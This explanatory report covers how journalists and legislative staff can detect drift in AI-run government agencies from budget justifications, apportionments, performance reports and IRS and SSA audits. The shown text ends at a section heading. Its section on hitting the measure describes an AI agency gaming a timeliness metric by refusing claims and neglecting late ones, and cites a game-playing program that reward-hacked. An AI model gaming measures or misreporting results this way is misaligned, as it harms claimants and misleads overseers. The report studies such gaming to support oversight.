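# Budgets, records requests and inspector general reports as checks on AI-run government agencies

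## What an automated agency is and what drift would look like

Government offices are giving AI a growing share of their routine work. Software reads applications, drafts letters and scores risks, and in some places it acts on cases without anyone approving each step. An automated agency is a government body in which AI systems make or prepare most decisions and much of the paperwork. Like any other agency, it can drift, meaning that a lasting gap opens between what it does and what the legislature or responsible minister told it to do. Journalists, legislative staff and researchers usually have to look for drift in outside records, which are documents or datasets about an agency that people outside it can obtain, such as budget papers, spending data and audit reports.

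### How far automation has gone

As of December 2026, no public source describes a national agency run by AI throughout. Agencies vary in how much they use AI, and in most of them staff use a chat tool but otherwise do their jobs as before. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an official who estimates that the US State Department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average.

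At a higher level of automation, software sorts cases and an officer decides them. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which rules on many asylum claims, has a text-analysis tool that flags applications for extra scrutiny. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that officers need special authorization before they raise the tool's findings in an interview. At a higher level still, software carries out a bounded task alone. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that the agency, the Pentagon's supply arm, already has nearly 200 bots running autonomously. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how a task force at Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a whole network-defense team of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work without a person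 prompting each step. This is still a plan, some way short of a fielded team.

The United Arab Emirates aims to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office. The government's first four agents include one for procurement and one for tax auditing. Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the country enlisted 17 partners for the effort in late November 2026, when the 50% was still a target.

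US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory. The 2025 edition has 3,611 active or planned uses, according to Sanders and Schneier's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026). They come from 41 agencies, and the total is 69% above the 2024 figure and five times the 2023 figure, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of that growth. Agencies marked 445 uses, about 12%, as high-impact AI, the US label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety. The Social Security Administration's list is short, but just over half of its entries (17) support service delivery and benefits processing.

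None of this measures how automated any single agency is. An entry may be a translation aid (there are 70) or a system involved in every claim. Among the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still in pilot or awaiting deployment. Agencies also compile the entries themselves, and there are known gaps.

Staff cuts are pushing some offices toward more automation. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, told the conference that Will covered that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does, was "untenable" because the resources were gone. He wanted the tools to do the work "and then report back to us", with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection favored keeping people in the loop at the same event. Rojas was talking about IT work, and one official's remark is weak evidence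 about a whole department. But the arrangement he described matters most to people outside the agency, because the software that does the work also reports on it.

### Delegation, and how agencies drift

In a democracy, the legislature passes laws and votes money, ministers direct how departments carry the laws out, and officials act on individual cases. (In the United States, the president and department heads play the ministers' part.) Political scientists treat each handover as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose work it cannot perfectly observe or control. According to McCubbins in *Abdication or Delegation?* (1999), the agent's choices leave the principal worse off when the agent can act without getting consent first, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check afterwards.

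McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explain why Congress often fails to correct a misbehaving agency by passing a new law. A statute is a bargain between the House, the Senate and the president, who want different things. As a made-up example, suppose the House wants a benefits agency to re-examine disability claims every 6 months, the Senate every 12 and the president every 24, and the law settles on 12. If the agency then slips to 18, the president prefers that to 12 and will veto any bill that restores the old interval. The same problem arises if the agency moves to any other interval between 6 and 24, because at least one of the three prefers it to the original deal and can block a return to 12. If the agency slips to 36, all three want a correction, but they now bargain from 36, so the president can hold out for something longer than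 12.

So even perfect monitoring may not bring the original policy back. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that legislators have to bind an agency beforehand, through its structure and procedures. They concede that this result depends on the agency and legislature dealing with each other only once; the outcome is less clear when they do so repeatedly. The evidence on procedures is also mixed. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla used a reform of Medicare's payments to physicians to test the related claim that procedures tilt agencies toward the groups legislators favor, and found evidence against it. The theory's point about timing still holds, in that a record that exposes a shift before the new practice settles in is much more useful than one that exposes it later.

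The theory assumes an agent with preferences of its own. An automated agency can drift without any, because a supplier updated a model or someone misread a clause when writing the instructions. It can also drift while staying within the text of the law. Law will always have gaps, as a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out, and capable AI systems may be good at finding them.

Carrying out a policy that critics detest is different from drift. Sanders and Schneier describe an office in the Department of Health and Human Services that hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those out of line with the administration's ideology. They observe that the objection there is to the policy, since agencies are supposed to comply with executive orders. Software that follows such an order faithfully has not drifted from the president's direction. It may have drifted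 from the statute, depending on what Congress told the office to fund, because an agency can easily drift from one without drifting from the other.

Drift comes in four kinds, which a benefits agency can illustrate:

- Pursuing a different goal: the law says to pay everyone who qualifies, and the agency steers by how little it pays out each month.
- Applying a rule differently: the law averages a claimant's earnings over a year, and the system looks only at the latest month, so it refuses seasonal workers.
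- Spending on something else: the legislature funds call-center staff, and the agency buys fraud-detection software with the money.
- Misreporting results: the agency reports deciding nearly all claims within 30 days, having restarted the clock whenever a claimant sent in a new document.

Misreporting can hide any of the others, which makes it the most awkward for someone who has only documents to go on.

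### Inspection and complaints

Legislatures have two ways of finding out that an agency has drifted, which McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, call police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, committees routinely look for trouble, for instance by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. With fire alarms, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot a breach, then waits for them to complain. Legislators who seem to neglect oversight may therefore have chosen to rely on fire alarms. Complaints take little of their time, and McCubbins and Schwartz add that complaints concern things constituents care about and let politicians claim credit for fixing the problem. Fire alarms were the usual form of congressional oversight when the paper was written.

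Automation interferes with complaints. People cannot object to what they do not know about, and USCIS does not tell asylum applicants when its tool has flagged them. AI-generated submissions can also overwhelm the channels for complaints. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI helped swamp public services with submissions. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-written ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most such floods, but the quickest remedies, including fees, often make access less fair. Fees would also fall on the journalists and claimants whose requests first reveal problems.

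### What automation changes

First, an agency can put a new practice into effect everywhere before the safeguards catch up. Mackler found in records from a lawsuit that USCIS expanded its asylum tool across the country before anyone had approved the privacy assessment that the E-Government Act requires. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media and has bought access to a platform that can analyze more than 8 billion posts a day, a scale at which people cannot review the output.

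Errors also become uniform. Human caseworkers misread a rule in different ways, so disagreement between two offices is a clue. A single system repeats the same misreading in every file, so no office stands out. Its past output can also affect its later decisions. ICE's Hurricane Score, an algorithm that estimated whether a person under supervision would abscond, took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring that person. Closer monitoring raised the score, and a higher score could justify closer monitoring. Uniformity does help investigators in one way, because a thousand identical refusals, once collected, prove a pattern that a thousand differing ones would not.

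In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that without new rules, advanced AI systems in the executive branch ("ExecAI") will strengthen the president against Congress and the courts. One reason is that these systems would replace human subordinates, who sometimes refuse orders because they have legal protection when an order is unlawful, may face prosecution under a later president, and have consciences. An AI system has none of these reasons to resist, and its makers will by default build it to obey. It also will not leak, and leaks are how the public learned of the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The three also argue that fast coordinated action may be over before a court can stop it, and that an AI system acting online may not reveal that it belongs to the government.

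Much of this depends on the words "by default". The opposing argument is that software can keep fuller logs than people do. A caseworker's reasons survive in memory and perhaps a line or two of notes. A system can store the time, inputs, model version and output of every decision, and an auditor can run old cases through it again. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves ask whether engineers could build government AI to send live updates to congressional committees, comply automatically with subpoenas, or even report wrongdoing to Congress.

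Logs have limits. Brookings notes that an administrator can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step, while the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. Logs also stay inside the agency until a statute, a request or an auditor gets them out. Good logs probably make up for lost witnesses when the agency is misapplying a rule, since thousands of logged decisions would show the error. When somebody has told the agency to pursue a different goal, the evidence is more likely to be an instruction or a conversation, so losing witnesses matters more.

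Finally, once AI drafts the performance figures, the budget text and the replies to information requests, much of the evidence about the system under scrutiny comes from the system itself. AI may also affect what outsiders can see at all. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun a pilot in which AI will manage the classification of sensitive information.

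### Who writes the records

It therefore matters who wrote a record. A self-report is an outside record whose content the agency produced, while an independent record is one whose content the agency did not produce and cannot edit. The division is not clean, because auditors often work from data the agency gave them. Internal files released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request agency records, are still self-reports, but officials wrote them for colleagues, and they can contradict the public version. The lawsuit records that Mackler cites show that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

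The table lists the main US records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit office of Congress. An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits and investigates it, reporting to both its head and Congress.

| Record | Who writes it | How often | Drift it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance plan and report (targets and results) | The agency (self-report) | Yearly | Different goal, if the targets move; misreporting, if another record disagrees |
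| Budget justification (the agency's explanation of its funding request to Congress) | The agency (self-report) | Yearly | Different goal; spending on something else |
| Apportionment (the legally binding release of appropriated money, by period or purpose) | The White House budget office, working from the agency's request | Yearly, with revisions | Spending on something else |
| Reprogramming notice (a move of money within one account to a new purpose) | The agency (self-report) | When a move needs notice to Congress | Spending on something else |
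| Contract and grant data | The agency (self-report) | Through the year, as the agency makes awards | Spending on something else; sometimes a different goal |
| AI use case inventory | The agency (self-report) | Yearly | A hint of a rule applied differently, when AI enters casework |
| Files obtained under FOIA | The agency, for its own use (self-report) | On request | Any kind, if the right file exists and the agency releases it |
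| Inspector general report | The inspector general (independent, though inside the agency) | Audits at irregular intervals; a summary to Congress twice a year | Misreporting; rule applied differently; spending on something else |
| GAO report | GAO (independent) | When Congress asks or a law requires it | Any kind, within the scope of the audit |
| Court ruling | Judges, on evidence from both sides (independent) | Case by case | Rule applied differently |

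## Writing down what the agency was told to do: laws, directions and performance plans

An outsider can identify drift only by comparing what the agency does with what the legislature or minister asked for. Before opening the records in the table above, the outsider therefore needs a baseline, which is a short, dated list of the agency's duties, each specific enough to check against a number or a file. The agency's performance plan is a less reliable baseline because the agency wrote it and, if it has drifted, may have changed its targets to match what it now does.

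### Building the baseline

The statute comes first, because only the legislature can change it. The reports that congressional committees publish alongside bills come next, and they often spell out what members expect in more detail than the law does. The US Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that such language in committee reports does not legally bind an agency. It is still evidence of what Congress wanted. Directions from the executive come third: executive orders, memos from the department head, and the staff manuals that turn both into instructions.

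Manuals are often the most precise of these. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, tells its staff to process paper individual returns within 13 working days. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) compares that limit with an average of 30 days in 2026 and 16 in 2025. The comparison depends on the units, because 13 working days span at least 17 calendar days. If GAO's averages are in calendar days, the 2025 average was within the limit and only the 2026 average exceeded it.

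Suppose a benefits agency must "decide claims accurately within 60 days". The table uses invented wording to show what an outsider might find about that duty.

| Source | Wording | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | "The agency shall decide each claim accurately within 60 days of filing." | Every claim counts, and the clock starts at filing |
| Committee report | "The committee expects the agency to contact claimants before closing a claim for missing documents." | Closing a file is no substitute for deciding it |
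| Department head's memo | "A person shall review every refusal that software proposes." | A safeguard that case files can confirm |
| Performance plan | "Decide 95% of complete claims within 60 days." | A number, for a narrower duty |

The plan is weaker than the law in two ways. The word "complete" lets the agency start the clock when the last document arrives, and the plan omits the word "accurately". A testable version of the statute would read: of all the claims people file in a fiscal year, the agency decides at least 95% within 60 calendar days of filing, and someone outside the agency who re-checks a random sample finds at least 95% of those decisions correct. This version specifies which claims count, when the clock starts, which days count, and who judges accuracy. The 95% is a judgment, since the law says "each claim" and no large agency decides every claim on time and correctly.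 The agency's own record before it automated may be a fairer threshold. Either way, the outside reviewer should choose the threshold before seeing the new results.

The wording of a performance measure can change the result a lot. Suppose 100,000 people file claims in a year. The agency decides 76,000 within 60 days and 4,000 later, closes 8,000 as incomplete, and leaves 12,000 waiting past the deadline. It can truthfully report that it made 95% of its decisions on time (76,000 of 80,000), but only 76% of the people who filed got a decision on time. If the re-check finds that one in ten of the timely decisions was wrong, about 68% of the people who filed got what the law promised.

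Some duties, such as treating claimants fairly, cannot be fully stated in one sentence. For these, the best an outsider can do is pick several partial measures, such as how often appeals succeed, and label them as stand-ins for the duty.

### The performance law, step by step

In the United States, the main source of targets is *The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*, which Congress updated in 2010 and again in 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies how to carry it out. The cycle runs like this:

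1. Each agency posts a strategic plan by the first Monday in February of the year after a president's term begins. It sets out the agency's mission and main goals. Under OMB's *Agency Strategic Planning* (2025), the plans for February 2026 must run to at least fiscal 2030.
2. An annual performance plan turns those goals into targets for the current year and the next. The law wants them in an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form" unless the agency has permission to do otherwise.
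3. The agency marks a few targets as priority goals, a step the 2010 update added.
4. Its leaders review progress on the priority goals at least once a quarter.
5. Once a year they also review progress on the strategic plan as a whole. OMB had asked for these strategic reviews since 2012, and the 2024 law made them compulsory.
6. An annual performance report compares results with targets, and must summarize the strategic review.

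The 2010 update also requires agencies to explain why their performance data can be trusted. According to FEDweek's summary, they must disclose how they checked the data, where it came from, how accurate it needs to be, where it falls short, and how they compensate. In an automated agency, this explanation is worth reading first because it should show whether the system that does the work also supplies the data. In September 2015, GAO studied how six agencies reported on the quality of their data and found that some had not given the required explanation for their priority goals.

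Agencies have a better record on the quarterly meetings. According to FEDweek, 20 of the 23 agencies GAO surveyed said they held data-driven reviews at least once a quarter. This is self-reported, though, and shows only that the meetings happened.

GAO's latest review, *Government Performance Management* (2026), covered four agencies, and only the Department of Homeland Security had carried out its 2025 strategic review. The State Department said it was busy restructuring. The Treasury had worked on its next strategic plan instead. Officials at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said OMB had told them not to do the review, but gave GAO no document to support this. OMB's guidance fully covered 10 of the law's 15 requirements for these reviews.

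OMB tells agencies that in a presidential transition year they need not report results for the previous administration's goals if those goals no longer fit current priorities. GAO says this is wrong because the law has no such exception. Under OMB's guidance, a target can disappear in the year when outsiders most want to know whether the agency changed course because its leaders ordered it to or for some other reason. Anyone keeping a baseline should therefore save a copy of each plan before an administration leaves office.

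The 2026 documents have appeared unevenly. The president's budget came out in April, about two months late, without the cross-agency goals that the law requires alongside it. The State Department published its strategic plan in January but by June had not set a date for a strategic review. The Department of Health and Human Services has issued a combined *FY 2025 Agency Performance Report & FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan*. In June, Performance.gov, the official site for these documents, held little beyond an archive and the president's management agenda, and OMB had not answered GAO's questions about the site.

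It is hard to establish how much Congress uses these reports. Members quote headline figures and question agency heads about them, but the documents often lack the information they want. When Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know how long callers to Social Security waited, her staff phoned the agency and timed it. *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* (Wagner, 2026) describes a raucous June hearing on the same subject at which the commissioner tried to shout over Democratic members. Neither episode suggests that committees work through performance plans goal by goal.

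Australia has a similar cycle. Its Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires government bodies to publish a corporate plan and then a performance statement comparing their results with the plan, which goes to Parliament in the annual report. The Auditor-General audits some of these statements, while US law has no equivalent routine audit of performance reports. Australian ministers also send many regulators a public statement of expectations, and the regulator replies with a statement of how it will meet them, which gives outsiders a signed, dated baseline. Because ministers in a parliamentary system usually command a majority in the lower house, the law and the minister's direction conflict less often than an act of Congress and a president's order.

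### Hitting the measure and missing the purpose

Suppose the benefits agency hands its claims to an AI system and judges the system by the share of claims decided within 60 days. On day 59 of one claim, the system finds that a medical record is missing. Asking for the record would make the decision late, which counts as a failure, while refusing the claim would count as a success because the decision is on time. Another claim is already 61 days old. Deciding it today would not raise the rate, and neither would deciding it next year, so the system does best by leaving it undecided and working on claims it can still finish on time. Even if every entry in the database is true, the rate goes up while claimants get worse treatment.

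People also game the targets their managers set. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. AI systems are more prone to the problem for three reasons. First, training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Second, a system may have only the target to go on, while a caseworker has usually met some claimants and knows what the benefit is for. Third, software applies a shortcut to every file at once.

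On the other hand, an agency can tell a modern AI system in plain words what a benefit is for, and the system may keep to that purpose more consistently than tired staff working to a quota. Whether it does depends on its instructions, which a performance report will not normally include.

If the agency also publishes how many refusals its appeals body overturns, that number would help reveal whether it is refusing incomplete claims on day 59. It would not reveal neglected late claims, so the agency would also have to publish how long its oldest cases have waited. A baseline should therefore include, for each target, at least one number that would get worse if the agency cheated on it.

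### Counting calls at the IRS

US taxpayers have a right to quality service, which includes prompt help. For more than two decades the IRS's best-known measure of such help was its telephone "level of service". The formula divides the number of callers who reach a representative by the number of calls the phone system routes to representatives. It leaves out callers whom the system directs to an automated answer and many of those who hang up early.

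For the 2024 filing season the IRS reported 88%, with an average wait of three minutes, and its commissioner told the Senate Finance Committee that it had beaten its goal of 85%. The inspector general for tax matters, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recalculated the rate in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025):

| Calls covered, 2024 | Level of service |
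|---|---|
| 33 main lines, filing season (the published figure) | 88% |
| All 60 staffed lines, filing season | 63% |
| 33 main lines, full fiscal year | 65% |
| 33 main lines, June only | 48% |

The 27 phone lines missing from the headline handled about a third of the calls that staff answered and had average waits of 17 to 19 minutes.

The gap is wider if we count how many callers spoke to a person. In the 2026 season the main lines received 32.8 million calls and staff answered 6.9 million, or 21%, according to the *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's internal taxpayer watchdog. The official rate for those lines was 73%. Both figures are correct, because the official rate included only about 9.5 million of the calls. Many of the other 23 million or so went to voicebots, automated agents that talk with the caller. Across all its lines, the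 IRS counted only 17% of voicebot calls as completed by the bot. About 46% of callers went on to a person and 14% hung up. The official rate leaves out callers who give up on the bot, so adding bots can raise the rate without helping anyone.

The measure also affected how the IRS used its staff. The agency moves employees onto the phones for the filing season, which is one reason the rate on the main lines fell from 92% in January 2024 to 48% in June. The National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, argued in a report quoted by Don't Mess With Taxes that chasing the goal had made the agency neglect its other phone lines and paper mail. In the 2026 season, staff who handle identity theft victims' cases spent 15% of their hours answering phones. Those cases took 600 days on average, though the Taxpayer Advocate Service says it is unclear how much of the delay comes from staffing.

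OMB and the Treasury choose the measures that go into the IRS's budget documents, and the IRS says it cannot change them alone. TIGTA answered that nothing stops the IRS from publishing more. It recommended that the IRS publicize the rate for all staffed lines throughout the year, along with the wait times. The IRS refused, saying that the rate doesn't capture callers' experience and that extra wait times would confuse people. It had already made one concession, describing its published figure as covering its "main" lines.

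The IRS had said it needed 3,500 new phone staff to reach an 85% level of service in 2026. Johnson and Holtzblatt recount in *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* that it hired about two-thirds of them, lowered the goal to 70%, and shortly afterwards announced that it was dropping level of service altogether. The replacement, the Assistor Service Rate, took effect on January 26, 2026, the day the filing season opened. It uses the old formula but adds live text chats, of which there were only about 12,000. The IRS scored 73% and beat its goal. GAO treats the two rates as comparable, and by that comparison service had fallen 14 points in a year, from 87%.

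Watchdogs had asked the IRS for years to replace this measure, so a new one is not suspicious in itself, but it could be harder to interpret. The IRS planned to introduce a "customer response rate" by October 1, 2026, combining calls and chats with several kinds of paper casework. This single figure can hold steady while phone service collapses, if the IRS answers enough letters. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that the new rate must also capture whether the taxpayer's problem was solved. The IRS said its satisfaction surveys were enough for voicebots and chatbots.

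### Social Security's zero-minute waits

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has gone further with automation. Automated calls on its national phone line rose from about 300,000 a month in fiscal 2024 to almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. New features include a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. The agency's headline measure is the "average speed of answer", which was about 15 minutes in 2025.

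SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the inspector general's audit that followed Warren's request, explains how the agency gets that number. The agency counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. About 23.8 million callers got a callback, after an average of 109 minutes. The other 9.3 million stayed on the line for an average of 59 minutes, a figure that Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) drew from the audit. Averaging 59 minutes for the second group with zeros for the first gives about 17 minutes, close to the published 15. Using the actual callback times instead gives about 95. That overstates the burden, because waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than listening to hold music, but most callers would say they waited much longer than 15 minutes.

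Another 25 million or so calls ended without any service, and the wait times don't include them. Some were callbacks the agency never made, because it cancels any left over at the end of the day.

The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate, and SSA (2025) publicized that conclusion. The figures were accurate in the sense that the agency had followed its own definitions. But Warren had also asked whether the public was getting complete information, and the audit's details suggest it wasn't.

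The 65% rise in callers served over a year needs similar care. By the audit's figures, automation accounts for all of it, and employees seem to have served fewer callers than the year before. The inspector general did not check the 2024 data, which came from a different phone system. For part of 2025, until it corrected the method in April, SSA counted each automated response as a call, so one person asking two questions counted twice. The audit confirmed the automated-call counts from May onwards, and unless SSA restated the earlier months, the yearly total is too high. Nobody knows how many automated callers got what they needed, because the survey after a call goes only to people who spoke to an employee.

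SSA has since reported still better numbers for fiscal 2026, with an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes and automation handling 40% of calls, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Staff moves and extra phone capacity probably shortened waits. The average hold time for callers who stayed on the line fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 in September 2025. The 5.6-minute average alone doesn't separate the later gain due to staffing and phone capacity from the gain due to more people taking callbacks.

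### Warning signs in the documents

None of these cases involved a false entry, which is a different problem and one for investigators. An outsider can spot this kind of gaming by laying several years of plans and reports side by side and looking for the following:

- A measure changes its definition or name. The useful response is to work out the old measure for the new year, as GAO did for the IRS. If the agency won't release the figures needed to do that, the change deserves more suspicion.
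- A measure disappears. In March 2025 SSA published 13 new phone statistics for the year to date, including callback waits. In July it removed most of its phone measures, callback waits among them. By August its site listed two, the calls that staff handled and the average speed of answer, and neither shows how long people wait for a callback. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, who is also chief executive of the IRS, told lawmakers that the agency had changed its measures so as not to discourage people from calling.
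- A target drops shortly before the agency meets it, as the IRS goal did in going from 85% to 70%.
- One category absorbs another. The IRS counted 751,000 paper returns that its contractors had scanned as electronic filings. GAO moved them back.
- A qualifying word appears, such as "main" lines or "complete" claims.
- A result is suspiciously smooth. IRS level of service in the filing season was 85.2%, 87.6% and 87.0% from 2023 to 2025, each time just over a goal of 85%. The monthly figures for 2024 ran from 48% to 92%.
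- A footnote warns that the years are not comparable. IRS officials told GAO this about automated calls before 2025, because a new phone system counts them differently. The change may be innocent, but it removes the "before" from any before-and-after comparison of automation.

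## Reading budget justifications, apportionments and reprogramming notices

An agency that hands work to AI often pays for it with money that used to pay staff, and its budget papers show signs of the change. They can also reveal spending on something the legislature did not fund. In the United States, these papers track an appropriation, a sum that Congress approves for stated purposes, from the first request to the signed contract.

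### One appropriation from request to contract

SSA pays for its staff, offices and computers from an account called Limitation on Administrative Expenses. The table shows what outsiders can see of such an account at each step, and how growing automation would appear there.

| Step | What outsiders can see | How automation would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's request to OMB | Usually nothing | Not visible |
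| Budget justification | Program descriptions, staff numbers, technology spending, reasons for changes | Fewer staff, larger software and cloud lines |
| Law and committee tables | A total for the account and a sum for each program | Often not at all, because the totals may stay flat |
| Apportionment | What OMB releases, by quarter or project, with footnotes | A new line for modernization, or leftover money going into technology |
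| Spending plan | Planned spending by category, when OMB has made the plan binding | Pay shrinking and contracts growing inside one program |
| Obligation | Individual contracts and grants | Purchases from AI and cloud suppliers |
| Reprogramming notice | Usually little, because the notice goes to congressional committees | One program shrinking to fund another |

The budget justification has the most detail. Agencies must post it on USAspending.gov within two weeks of sending it to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Agency Justification of the President's Budget* (2022). The Office of Management and Budget clears most justifications before they go to Congress, so they give the president's position, which may differ from what agency officials wanted.

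Two tables in the Appendix to the president's budget are the most useful for tracking automation. One breaks down each account's spending by what the money buys, such as pay, equipment or grants. The other counts staff in full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time for a year. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Budget Summary Table and Other Key Tables* lists a request for $14.869 billion for the administrative account and 51,820 full-time equivalents.

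Congress provided $14.843 billion for 2026, according to the legislative news site Legis1, so the request is only 0.2% higher. A nearly flat total can hide a big change in how the money is spent. An agency that spends $10 billion on pay and $2 billion on technology could move $1 billion from pay to technology and ask for the same sum next year. The Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, the justification for this account, has separate tables of technology spending and technology projects that would help a reader notice such a shift. The prose is less helpful because its terms can be vague. In its *FY27 President's Budget Overview* (2026), the agency promises a "digital-first approach", which could mean that software books appointments or that it decides claims.

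The Appendix spending tables have columns for last year's actual spending, this year's enacted amount and next year's request. Spending for fiscal 2026 appears as a request in the papers published in 2025, as an estimate in those published in 2026 and as a result in those published in 2027. If actual pay is well below the estimate and actual contract spending is well above it, the agency made the change after Congress voted.

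Congress can pass appropriations late. The president signed the fiscal 2026 law covering SSA on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of FY2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations* (2026). Appropriations laws mostly give each account a lump sum. The committees list sums for individual programs in tables that accompany the bill. Agencies usually keep to these sums, even where they are not legally binding, because the committees can retaliate the following year.

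OMB then apportions the money, normally within 30 days of the law's enactment. It can release money by quarter, by project or both, and hold some back for later years. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025) explains that footnotes labeled "A" are legally binding and those labeled "B" are informational. Officials who spend beyond an apportionment violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to commit money they do not have and carries criminal penalties.

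An easily overlooked line in SSA's apportionments shows expired balances, meaning money left from earlier years, moving into the live account. *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, a page on OpenOMB, a website that republishes apportionment files, lists $45 million on that line. In an earlier OpenOMB file for the same account, OMB raised the line by $155 million to $260.5 million. The account's appropriation lets SSA spend leftover administrative money on information technology if it notifies the appropriations committees. SSA can therefore leave a job unfilled and spend the saved pay on software a year or more later.

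### Three ways to move money

An agency can still move money after Congress has voted, and how far the money moves determines whether anyone is told. The rules below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (2023).

| Move | Is it allowed? | Typical notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Within one program, for example from pay to software | Yes, if the spending serves the program's purpose | None |
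| From one program to another in the same account (reprogramming) | Yes, unless a law restricts it | Advance notice above a threshold |
| From one account to another (transfer) | Only if a law permits it | Advance notice, often with a cap |

Reprogramming thresholds vary by department. In 2017 the Labor Department had to notify the appropriations committees before adding $500,000 or 10% to a program, whichever was less. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had a threshold of $5 million or 10%, whichever was less, and had to give 15 days' notice. It could also transfer up to 5% of an appropriation to another account with 30 days' notice, as long as the receiving account grew by no more than 10%.

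Suppose a benefits agency under Labor's rule has one account with two programs, $200 million for deciding claims and $4 million for hearing appeals. The limit for adding money to appeals is $400,000, because 10% of $4 million is less than $500,000, so the agency must notify Congress before moving $450,000 from claims to appeals. But it can cut $30 million of pay in the claims program and spend the money on AI that decides claims without notifying anyone, because the money stays in the program, even though this is a larger change for claimants.

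Homeland Security's 2023 rule went further, also requiring notice of any reprogramming that contracted out work federal employees were doing, or that cut a program's money or personnel by 10% or more. That would cover some replacements of staff with AI, but an agency might argue that buying software is not contracting out, or that a swap inside one program is not a reprogramming. It could also cut staff by 9% a year, staying under the threshold while removing about a quarter of them in three years. A committee that wants to know about such swaps can add a notice requirement to its bill that explicitly mentions software.

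### Breaches that surfaced years later

On September 25, 2017, five days before the end of the fiscal year, the Labor Department moved $498,095 into a grant program that helps women enter apprenticeships. The sum was $1,905 below the $500,000 limit but more than 10% of the program's funding, so the department should have notified Congress first. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) shows that the department did not report the breach until October 7, 2024. The department said that nobody had meant to break the law and that it could not identify a responsible individual.

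The department never sent a notice, but an outsider could have compared the program's actual 2017 spending with the committee table, seen a rise of more than 10%, and asked committee staff for one. The test is crude, because money left from earlier years can also raise spending, but it uses only published figures.

The Labor report is one of nine that agencies sent GAO in fiscal 2025. Most describe ordinary muddle, and three bear on automation:

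- The Agriculture Department spent $951 million between fiscal 2018 and 2024 that OMB had never apportioned. Its budget office had stopped requesting the apportionments and had dropped a footnote that used to cover the gap. The omission began before OMB published apportionments, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare.
- An Agriculture office bought $2.6 million of tracking software and devices for its vehicles in 2021 without the chief information officer's approval, which the law required for technology projects above $25,000. The purchase had gone through the process for non-technology requests. The department noticed at the end of 2023 and reported it in January 2025. An agency could misfile an AI purchase in the same way.
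- The Army National Guard relied on software to track the bonuses its units promised. The system malfunctioned and was offline for a substantial part of fiscal 2021 and 2022, and the units committed $102 million more than Congress had provided.

Agencies mostly write these reports about themselves, and GAO does not audit them. The nine cases are therefore a minimum, and the reported delays cover only the breaches that agencies eventually admitted.

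### "Enacted" sums that Congress had not enacted

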